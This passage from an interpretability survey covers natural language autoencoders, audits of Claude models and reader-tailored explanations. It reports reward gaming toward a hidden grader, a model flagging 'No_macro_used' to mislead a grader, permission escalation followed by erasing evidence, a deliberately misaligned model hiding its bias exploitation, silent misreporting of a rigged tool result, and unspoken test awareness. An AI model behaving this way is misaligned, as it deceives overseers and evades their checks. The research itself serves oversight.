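The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, so a value of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation. Taking a difference is useful because whatever the two explanations share should mostly cancel out, including invented details such as a sentence about painting in a white jacket, which was not in the prompt.

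At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the couplet, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, with about equal frequency. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers could use an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning, and the same replacement consistently produced "mouse". The weak results on Opus may therefore be partly due to the choice of layer.

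The couplet is good evidence that a direction computed from the explanation can affect the rhyme. It's weaker evidence that the model had a plan of the kind described, because the edited text contains the word "mouse" and the added vector might make that word more probable everywhere.

### Odd numbers and hidden graders

Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but its system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model always picked an odd number when that line was absent, but almost always picked an even one when it was present, without ever mentioning the reward. NLA explanations indicated that even numbers earned a reward and that the request might be an alignment test, which checks whether the model behaves as its makers intend.

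The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations of a single token, the bracket that closes the line of code. They averaged the resulting vectors over five explanations and repeated the procedure ten times. Adding the average at that token produced many more odd numbers than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. Since the edit contained no instruction to favour odd numbers, the vector probably changed something the model uses to choose between odd and even.

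A random vector is a weak baseline, though. The new direction might make the model more obedient in general, which would also produce odd numbers. Researchers could test this by making the same edit when the user asks for an even number and the code rewards odd ones. The setting is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

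A similar pattern appeared in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. A task forbade macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. The model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Its written output contained nothing about a grader, but the NLA explanations referred to one and described the variable as a way to mislead it.

### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The mention of vodka was probably not the cause, because NLA explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker writing in English.

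Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In all five, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

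This case is the most persuasive because the explanations led to a prediction about something outside the model that people could check. Explanations can do this even if some of them are false. The researchers recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and other methods to test them, as they also did in a case involving a rigged calculator.

### Unspoken suspicion of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to do so. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

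Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed this, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make that belief more or less likely and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly. For each transcript, they produced explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses. A language model then judged whether any explanation referred to a test, rather than just describing a task that looks like one. Two of the researchers checked 186 of these judgments and agreed with 97%.

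Anthropic first compared 16 evaluations with real use. The explanations indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts for ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote about being tested. Anthropic reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations on its website. The judge flagged two of 50 transcripts from the company's own use of its coding tool, and both were about designing evaluations.

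For the second comparison, they steered the model. They took its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested, subtracted those on a matched ordinary prompt, and added or subtracted the difference at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added the difference and fell when they subtracted it. They had also steered against awareness during the audit of Opus 4.6. In the three evaluations from that audit with measurable awareness before steering, stronger steering reduced it more.

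The last comparison used more realistic prompts. For example, a formal multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness was equal or lower for the realistic versions in all eleven evaluations, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

The steering result is the least informative of the three. The added vector was present at the layer that the NLA reads, so the verbalizer may have just detected that vector. The other two comparisons changed the text, and a verbalizer that inferred the text from the activation could have recognised a test on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than when the model is asked a follow-up question, because the verbalizer has only one activation to reason from.

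The percentages also shouldn't be read as degrees of belief. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly mentioned a test, because 50 random tokens can easily miss a short passage. If signs of suspicion appeared in only 20 of a response's 4,000 tokens, a sample of 50 would miss them about 78% of the time. The measure is more useful for comparing tests.

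### Auditing a misaligned model

To test whether NLAs help with a complete investigation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One bias favored recipes with chocolate, and a more harmful one discouraged recommending a visit to the doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

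The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the model and use tools. It succeeded if it found that the model behaved oddly because it knew about the biases and was exploiting them. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA but no access to the training data, and in less than 3% without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's explanations described this as a known reward-model bias.

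Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They supplied features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agent found. They also didn't help when the agent could search the initial training data, because a query such as "reward model" led almost immediately to the invented study.

The researchers probably made success easier by reading a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the explanations mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

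The verbalizer also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained knowledge of the Oxford study. Its explanations may have come partly from that knowledge instead of from the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out what the model knows. That is useful to an auditor, who mainly wants to find the hidden motive, but it makes the audit weaker evidence that each explanation accurately describes its activation.

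Anthropic has also used NLAs on models that nobody had deliberately made misaligned. Bazzani and Mossing describe two examples from the company's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs showed cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. An early version of Mythos Preview found a way to give itself more permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLA explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

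### False claims and hidden codes

NLA explanations contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts, had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the explanations into separate claims, and checked each one against the texts. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports how often the claims were false.

| Kind of claim | Example | Share true |
|---|---|---|
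| Theme | The text is about records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named entity | The text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, when a passage was about Korean historical records, an explanation might name a real Korean chronicle that the passage never cited. For the activation at "for" in Mara's sentence, the theme "travel plans" would therefore deserve more trust than the detail "a flight from Lisbon".

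The researchers also produced explanations for the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims made at several tokens were more often true than claims made at only one. However, neighbouring activations share most of their context, so the verbalizer can make the same mistake at each of them, and agreement among the ten explanations is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

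The reconstructor can also be used to check claims, because deleting a false claim should do little harm to the reconstruction. On average, deleting true claims hurt more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims hurt more when they were related to the text. But the differences were too noisy to tell whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as FVE rose. Outside researchers have since started an NLA from deliberately false summaries and obtained almost the same FVE.

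All of these checks cover statements about the text. A statement such as "the model suspects a test" cannot be checked against the text, and the same rates may not apply to it.

A different worry is that the two models might develop a private code. The verbalizer could use sentence order or unusual synonyms, for example, to send the reconstructor information that no human reader would notice. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

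FVE did fall considerably when the researchers removed contradictory claims or cut the explanation to two or three sentences, but this is weaker evidence of a code because these changes remove content as well as style. The quality of the writing declined steadily during training, and they think a code could still emerge if training went on long enough. Another way to cheat would be to copy the whole text into the explanation. This is impossible for longer texts because an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens, but the verbalizer does sometimes quote parts of the text.

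### The changes of November 2026

Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tried to correct several of these weaknesses. The original verbalizer reads one layer at one token, but a model may represent different things at different depths. For some of the Taboo models, the verbalizer named the secret word more reliably from an earlier layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. The new verbalizer reads the activations from layers 8 to 35 together, but the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24.

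It also receives a weighted average of the activations at all earlier tokens, with weights that the network learns. This helped it identify the period in which a book was written but made little difference on the other tests.

Their third change adds a reward for true claims. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the text so far and four possible continuations, then gives each explanation a score $s$ from 1 to 9 for accuracy. Training adds

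$$\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4},\qquad \beta=0.0213,$$

to the reconstruction reward, which makes accuracy responsible for about half of the variation in the total. When the researchers used this kind of reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. For an announcement from Cornell's Korean language programme, the original NLA had wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the new one wrote only of an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". They therefore limited the reward to 50 extra steps after the normal 500. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate and increased vagueness only a little, although the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

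With all three changes, the NLA beat the original recipe on most tests, including tests of latent knowledge (things the target model represents but can't report when asked). But the reward for truth leaves out claims that Opus can't check, including claims about the target model's inner state, so the training directly improves only statements that a reader could have checked against the text.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that explanations can lose useful content as reconstruction improves. Every test score improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at mentioning how the model might have solved a mathematics problem and at indicating when a book was written. A short explanation can include only a limited amount of information, and a detail that matters to an auditor may help very little in reconstructing the activation.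 This is a direct problem for the view that the best explanation is the one that allows the best reconstruction.

Another of their tests gave the model multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and asked whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither the changes nor longer training improved the results. The activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

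To make long transcripts less work to read, they trained a separate version to describe the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations. Whether averaging helps depends on how widely the information is spread. When Qwen had invented a fact and failed to admit it, averaging over the invented passage made the explanations more likely to reveal the invention. In the Taboo game, the secret word was easiest to read at the token that opens the reply, and averaging diluted it.

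### Differences between two models

Auditors often want to know what further training has changed in a model, but training a new NLA for every altered copy would be expensive. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, from October 2026, tested whether the original NLA still works on altered copies of four open models. FVE fell little or not at all for the Taboo versions of Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models, but for Llama 3.3 70B it fell by between 0.24 and 0.39 on prompts about the secret word. A version of Qwen trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, many of them code, had changed too much for the NLA to be usable.

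*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also applied unchanged verbalizers to Taboo models. Across twelve of these models, the secret word appeared in the explanations for 14% to 27% of tokens.

Subtracting the original model's activation from the altered model's should leave mainly what the extra training changed. But the verbalizer had been trained only on whole activations, so the October study first used word analogies to test whether it could handle sums and differences. For example, adding the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man" should produce an explanation that mentions "queen". At the most informative token, explanations of such combinations contained the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never contained the subtracted one. The combinations still produced the expected word 77% to 82% of the time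 when the activation for the word in the position of "woman" never did so alone, so the verbalizer wasn't relying only on associations with that word.

Neuronpedia, which hosts public NLAs, reports a similar ability from informal trials. A verbalizer given the direction of a single sparse autoencoder feature sometimes wrote a reasonable label for that feature.

The study then gave Taboo models and their originals the same neutral prompts and had the verbalizer describe the differences between their activations. For most of the models, some explanations named the secret word. Tokens before the user's message worked best for this, so an auditor could find the word without asking the model anything. A few correct explanations are weak evidence that the verbalizer detected the word, because it mentioned "book", one of the secret words, for nearly every model.

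The method was less successful with models trained on bad advice about investments, medicine or extreme sports. An auditing program tried to identify what the training had changed, and a grader marked its reports from 1 to 5. The reports based on NLAs averaged 2.67, against 3.18 for activation oracles and 3.55 for a specialised method that combines several simpler ways of reading the change. A program that could only question the models scored 1.80. The NLA explanations usually began with the genre and format of a text and mentioned the subject of the bad advice only in passing, so the auditing program tended to overlook it. This probably results from the warm start, in which the verbalizer learns from summaries that list features such as genre and format.

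Further reinforcement learning on differences, with a bonus whenever the explanation contained the right word, helped. After training on six secret words and a set of analogies, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was tested on seven new secret words and named the right one in 35.8% of explanations, up from 9.2%. The gain for Gemma 3 12B was much smaller, from 5.9% to 10.0%. Both this bonus and Bazzani and Mossing's reward for true claims require someone to know part of the answer in advance, a requirement that reconstruction was supposed to remove.

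## The view that an explanation should be written for a particular person

On the view that an explanation should be written for a particular person, explaining means answering someone's question, and a list of true statements about a network explains little until someone selects from it for a reader. A natural language autoencoder, for example, writes several hundred tokens about one activation without any information about who will read them. A user such as Mara, who needs to know that her travel assistant has assumed a morning flight, has no use for most of that text.

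### Explanation as conversation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. Miller complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, although the experts who understand a system best are poorly placed to judge what would help others.

Miller drew four main conclusions. People expect an explanation to give one or two causes rather than a complete list. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They explain things as part of a conversation, adjusting to what they think the other person already believes. They also usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they mention only what happened. If Mara asks why the assistant chose four instead of five, she may want to hear about the drive to the airport, but if she asks why it chose four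 in the morning instead of the afternoon, she needs to hear about the assumption it made.

The psychologist Denis Hilton, on whom Miller draws, separates finding the cause of an event from telling someone the cause. Hilton says the second step should follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation: a speaker should say what they have good reason to believe, say as much as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear.

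An experiment by Slugoski and colleagues suggests that people adapt explanations to their listener without being told to. Participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George's character, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants tended to pick causes that their listener didn't know about. The experiment doesn't show whether listeners understood more as a result.

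Halpern and Pearl made this idea precise. In their model, a listener has a set of situations that she considers possible, and an explanation helps by ruling some of them out. One explanation, $C_1$, has more explanatory power than another, $C_2$, for an event $E$ if

$$P(E\mid C_1) > P(E\mid C_2),$$

where the probabilities are the listener's. Suppose Mara thinks it equally likely that the assistant took "six" to mean morning or evening. She expects it to suggest 4 a.m. with probability 0.8 in the first case and never in the second, so for her the suggestion has a probability of 0.4. Hearing that the assistant assumed a morning flight raises this to 0.8. Hearing that her message mentioned an alarm leaves it at 0.4, because she wrote the message. An engineer who has already seen the assumption in a log would learn nothing from either sentence.

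Extra information can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Adding irrelevant facts about him made the predictions less extreme in both cases, apparently because people assumed that everything they were told mattered. In a later experiment, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts had been picked at random. Similarly, if an NLA explanation opens with three sentences about genre and format, readers could give less weight to the one sentence that matters.

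Leaving things out also has drawbacks. Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations of a program that recommended songs, and varied how correct and how complete the explanations were. Correct and complete explanations gave people the most accurate understanding of the program but took more effort. Explanations that were correct but incomplete were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification.

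### A model that keeps track of its user

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, argue that language models should take over fitting an explanation to its reader. In what they call agentic interpretability, a model actively helps a person understand it over several turns of conversation. The model tracks what the person knows and where they are confused, and the person gradually comes to understand the model better.

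A model can represent its user implicitly, for example by continuing to take into account the user's earlier remark that they know nothing about gravitational waves. It can also keep an explicit record of what the user has understood so far. Kim and colleagues argue that without either, a model has to guess what the user needs or write far too much.

Miller describes an early precedent for this idea, Alison Cawsey's program EDGE, which explained complex subjects in dialogue. EDGE stored what the user knew about the subject and how expert they were. It updated this record by asking questions such as "Do you know X?" and by noting when the user asked for clarification. Cawsey tried it on only a few people, without a formal comparison.

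Activation oracles also answer follow-up questions, but they don't offer information unprompted or adapt to the person asking. A model that volunteers information would be more useful to people who don't know what to ask. The proposal's weakness is that the model's account of itself may be wrong. Kim and colleagues accept that models have little insight into why they do some things well and others badly, and that a deceptive model could mislead its user. They recommend inspecting a network's internals directly when the stakes are high.

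They suggest that future research combine the two by altering a model's internal states during the conversation and asking it to explain what changed. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with evidence that the researchers control. However, an honest but mistaken model might contradict that evidence just as often.

To find out whether a conversation has worked, Kim and colleagues propose testing how well the person can predict the model afterwards. For a new input $x_i$, let $c_i$ be what the model does, such as refusing or answering, and let $\hat c_i$ be the person's prediction. The score over $n$ inputs is

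$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat c_i=c_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who scores 12 out of 20 before the conversation and 17 on a comparable set afterwards has probably learned something about the model. Someone who scores 12 both times has not, even if the conversation felt enlightening. The test is still no proof of faithfulness, since a person can learn when a model refuses from a false story about why.

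*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the resulting interpretation depends on the course of the conversation, so two auditors who ask different follow-up questions may reach different accounts of the same model. Neither conversation can easily be repeated under controlled conditions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model should write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, which others can share and criticise. The summaries would expose disagreements between the two auditors, but not the questions that either failed to ask.

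### From evidence to wording

A system that writes explanations for particular people should first collect the evidence about the target model, before it considers the reader. For a claim from an NLA, the evidence could include how many neighbouring tokens produced the same claim and whether an experiment supports it. Grice's rule that speakers should have good reason for what they say applies here, because many of the specific details in NLA explanations are false.

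The system estimates what the reader knows and why they are asking. A job title is a poor substitute for this estimate, because two engineers may need different explanations if one wants to repair a fault and the other wants to know whether to delay a release.

Next, the system chooses what to include. It can leave out what the reader already knows and what doesn't bear on their question. It should keep any claim whose absence would leave the reader with a false belief, even if the reader hasn't asked about it.

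It chooses the words only after that. Miller discusses work by Malle and colleagues on how small changes of wording alter what a listener infers. "She went back because the key is in the house" suggests that the speaker agrees about the key, while "because she thinks the key is in the house" leaves this open. Wording matters in the same way in explanations of internal states. "The flight is in the morning" and "the assistant assumed that the flight was in the morning" could both describe Mara's case, but only the second indicates that there may be something to correct.

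Replacing "residual stream" with "the numbers inside the model" changes only the wording of an explanation, so a checker can ask whether both versions make the same claims. Leaving out the layer where an assumption arose changes the content, so a checker must also judge whether the reader needed to know the layer.

*PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that covers several of these steps for machine-learning predictions. A language model turns the structured output of existing explanation methods into text, using a small preference model that represents the style a user wants. Separate modules check that the numbers match the evidence, that nothing required is missing and that the style is right. The user's feedback then updates the preferences. Because the checks require complete information, the system is better suited to changing the wording than to leaving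 things out.

The last step is to handle follow-up questions. If a reader asks "How do you know?", the system should go back to the evidence instead of elaborating on its previous answer. It can also question the reader. Miller describes Douglas Walton's proposal that the explainer test whether the listener can apply the explanation to something new, because people often believe they have understood when they haven't.

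### A calculator that returned the wrong answer

A case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows that only some parts of an explanation can vary between readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which a user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem, whose answer is 491, and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer. The system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but it also included an instruction to report results accurately.

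The NLA explanations suggested that the model had computed 491 before the tool ran and then relied on that result in its reply. They mentioned deception and an incorrect result only at the token where the model misreported the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

They used an attribution graph of the reply to check the account of the calculation. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem. The graph indicated that the model used both its early answer and the tool's output, but relied more on its early answer. This supports the claim about where 491 came from, but is much weaker evidence about deception.

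An ordinary user, an engineer and an auditor would each ask a different question about this case. The italicized claims in the versions below must stay the same for all three readers, though their wording may change.

| Reader and question | Explanation |
|---|---|
| User: "Can I rely on 491?" | *491 is correct, but the calculator tool returned 492. The assistant probably used an answer it had worked out itself, and it didn't tell you that the two disagreed.* Check the tool before you use it again. |
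| Engineer: "Why did the model use its own result instead of the tool's?" | *The tool returned 492 instead of the correct 491. The model probably calculated 491 before the call and relied on that, and its reply omitted the mismatch.* Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem and outweighed the tool's output in the attribution graph. Test whether the model also overrides tools that are right. |
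| Auditor: "Why did the model stay silent instead of reporting the mismatch?" | *The model reported the correct answer, 491, without disclosing that the tool had returned 492. It probably relied on its own earlier calculation.* The system prompt hid tool outputs from the user but required accurate reporting. NLA explanations mention deception only at the misreported answer, which suggests that the model noticed the discrepancy but is weak evidence about intent. |

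Both versions should include the word "probably", because the user's version, though short, should not sound more certain than the auditor's. If the operator had a real security reason for hiding tool outputs, the user's version could replace 492 with "a different number", but it would still have to include the mismatch.

A shorter explanation, "The assistant used the tool you asked for and got 491," might please the user more. But it would lead her to trust a broken tool, even though its number is correct and it describes what she expected to happen.

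The engineer needs to know about the "ends with 91" features to find the fault. The auditor's version can leave them out unless someone disputes where the answer came from, so the auditor doesn't simply get more detail than everyone else.

### What user studies measure

Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations help people, and the answer depends on what the experimenters measure. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable) and from utility (whether it helps someone achieve a goal). Studies that report only how much people liked or trusted an explanation do not directly measure faithfulness or utility.

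Many studies begin with feature attributions, which divide a prediction among the inputs that went into it. ("Features" here are inputs such as a person's income, not directions in activation space.) A common method, SHAP, gives input $i$ the share

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs and $f(S)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The formula averages how much input $i$ changes the prediction when it joins each possible group of other inputs.

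Suppose a program estimates a loan applicant's chance of repaying as 50% with no information about her, 70% given only her income, 60% given only her credit history, and 90% given both. Income adds 20 points on its own and 30 after credit history, so its share is the average, 25 points. Credit history adds 10 points on its own and 20 after income, so its share is 15. The starting value and the two shares add up to 90. A language model can turn this into "Her income was the main reason, and her credit history also helped."

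People tend to like prose explanations. In a pilot study with 20 participants, *LLMs for XAI* (2024) found that 12 preferred prose and four preferred graphs. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), a general audience found prose versions of SHAP results more convincing in 93.2% of cases. But a false explanation can also be convincing, so neither result shows that readers learned anything true.

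Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people explanation charts from seven decision scenarios, with and without text written by a language model. Adding the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding of the system by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust in it by 0.26. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most. A statistical analysis suggested that people trusted the system more partly because they felt they understood it better. The study didn't test whether their understanding was correct, so it can't show whether the extra trust was justified.

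TalkToModel did better on a test with right answers. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which lets people ask about a prediction program in ordinary language. A language model translates each question into a small set of commands. The system then runs the matching analysis and inserts the results into prewritten sentences, which prevents it from inventing details.

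Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel on a program that predicts diabetes, with 45 healthcare workers and 13 people trained in machine learning. Each participant answered five questions with it and five similar ones with a conventional dashboard of charts.

| | TalkToModel | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 86.2% | 74.7% |
| Healthcare workers: answers correct | 91.8% | 66.1% |
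| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 93.9% | 73.8% |
| Machine-learning group: answers correct | 100% | 62.5% |
| Median time per question | 76 seconds | 159 seconds |

About 73% of the healthcare workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard, compared with 54% of the machine-learning group, although the latter had done even better with it. One person in the machine-learning group said they would rather look at the data themselves. Participants answered questions about facts of the program, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient, so the study is good evidence that conversation makes such facts easier to find. It didn't test whether people could predict the program's behaviour or make better medical decisions.

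Evidence on whether explanations help people understand or predict a model is less consistent. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, report that readers in the *Tell Me a Story!* study understood a program's reasoning much better from prose than from the raw SHAP output. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found that prose explanations of household energy forecasts didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks, which included estimating how far off a forecast was and predicting how it would change with different inputs. On the first of these, accuracy was 39.2% with the prose and 41.7% with the same data alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

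However, all 2,730 judgments in that study came from two language models standing in for human readers. Language models can read a table of attributions more easily than most people, so they may have had less to gain from prose. Kim and colleagues also suggest using language models as substitute readers while developing explanation methods. The results would need checking with people before anyone relied on them.

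All of these experiments used explanations of outputs, not internal states. Studies that gave readers explanations of internal states tested other things. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well labels fitted a feature's activating texts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator when they audited the deliberately misaligned model. An explanation of an internal state is probably harder for an ordinary person to use than a sentence about income and credit history, because she can't compare it with anything she already knows.

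### Explanations for different readers

Asking a language model to write for beginners doesn't guarantee a text that suits them. In *ELI-Why* (2025), GPT-4 answered 400 general "why" questions for readers at three levels of education. Participants acting as teachers matched the answers to the intended level only about half the time.

*Mind the Prompt* (2026) found something similar with explanations of software-generated plans, written for AI experts, experts in the subject or people with no expertise. Readers identified the intended audience in 49.8% of responses about construction and 62.4% of responses about agriculture. They recognised explanations for non-experts least often, 36.7% of the time for construction and 23.3% for agriculture. The study suggests that personalisation is hard to detect when the content stays highly technical, as it would if a model simplified the sentences but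 kept the same facts.

A reader can benefit from an explanation without being able to name its intended audience, so these studies are only indirect evidence about usefulness. But they do show that naming an audience in the prompt, such as "for a non-expert", is not enough to ensure that the explanation suits that audience.

Tailoring can also introduce errors. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) tested explanations of film recommendations. Language models avoided jargon for ordinary users and used more technical terms for people who knew about recommendation software. But if the prompt contained nothing about a user's preferences, the models invented a viewing history or a favourite genre. They also ignored the real viewing history whenever the prompt included technical information about the recommendation software. An explanation can therefore be wrong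 about the reader as well as the model, and checking only its claims about the model would miss the errors about the reader.

### Following wrong advice

The most serious objection to explanations fitted to a particular person is that they may persuade people without informing them. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested several ways of explaining an AI system's advice about loan applications. Each of the 306 participants judged ten applications. For each application, they first decided on their own, then saw the system's advice, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their decision.

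One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore explanations through a dashboard, a scripted conversation, a scripted conversation adapted to the user, or a free conversation with a language model. The adapted version tailored the content as well as the wording, by asking people which three facts about the applicant had most influenced their first decision and steering the conversation towards those facts.

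The last two columns of this table cover cases where the person's first decision and the advice differed. They give the average share of these cases in which people ended with the correct decision.

| Explanations | Final accuracy | Switched to correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted conversation | 67% | 60% | 23% |
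| Adapted conversation | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| Language model | 63% | 48% | 11% |

All four kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, but none significantly improved accuracy. People became much worse at resisting wrong advice, especially with the language model. The adapted conversation did not significantly improve trust or people's ability to tell when to follow the advice, compared with the ordinary scripted one.

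The language-model group also had the least accurate idea of which facts influenced the AI system, although they spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something more deeply than they do. They added the language-model condition after registering their plan for the study, so the result for that group deserves more caution than the others.

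Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to judge whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Even with neutral explanations, people followed the predictions significantly more often than with none. Extremely persuasive explanations had less effect and slowed people down. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

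An exploratory analysis showed that the explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. An earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, with more than 1,500 participants, had a similar result. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's decisions even when the decisions were wrong.

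The mere presence of text may be part of the reason. Lukassen and colleagues used language models as readers and report that explanations raised the models' confidence, as did placebo text without useful content. In another task, the explanations appeared to make the readers worse at noticing forecasts based on abnormal data, because the prose made the strange inputs seem reasonable.

It is less clear whether fitting a text to its reader makes it more persuasive. Marusich and colleagues cite several studies in which personalised messages were more persuasive, but also one in which targeting political messages made no difference. For explanations, I expect the larger risk is telling readers what they want to hear. Miller describes experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people preferred to explain a patient's symptoms with a single disease even when two separate diseases were more probable.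 Training a system on readers' ratings would therefore tend to reward simple explanations. In the calculator example, an auditor who already suspected deception might rate "the model lied about the tool" highly, although the evidence on intent comes from explanations at a single token.

### Proposed safeguards

PONTE's checks catch changed numbers and missing information in an explanation, and TalkToModel's prewritten sentences prevent invented content. Both safeguards depend on the underlying evidence being right. If an NLA produces the false claim that Mara is flying from Lisbon, and this enters the evidence as a fact, an explanation that repeats the claim will pass a check against the evidence.

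Other safeguards try to change how people read. Marusich and colleagues cite experiments in which people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was, and in which permanent disclaimers improved their judgment about when to rely on a language model. He and colleagues cite evidence that making people think about a problem before they accept advice can reduce overreliance. In their own study, however, everyone made a decision before seeing the advice, and those given explanations still followed it too readily. Their adapted conversation, which asked people to compare their reasons with the system's, didn't solve the problem either.

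A shared record could address differences between versions by giving every reader the same few central claims, with the same degree of certainty, and a link to the evidence and to whatever their own version leaves out. The engineer and the auditor could then see that they had read different accounts of the calculator, and why. An ordinary user probably wouldn't open the record, so her version has to be safe to read on its own.

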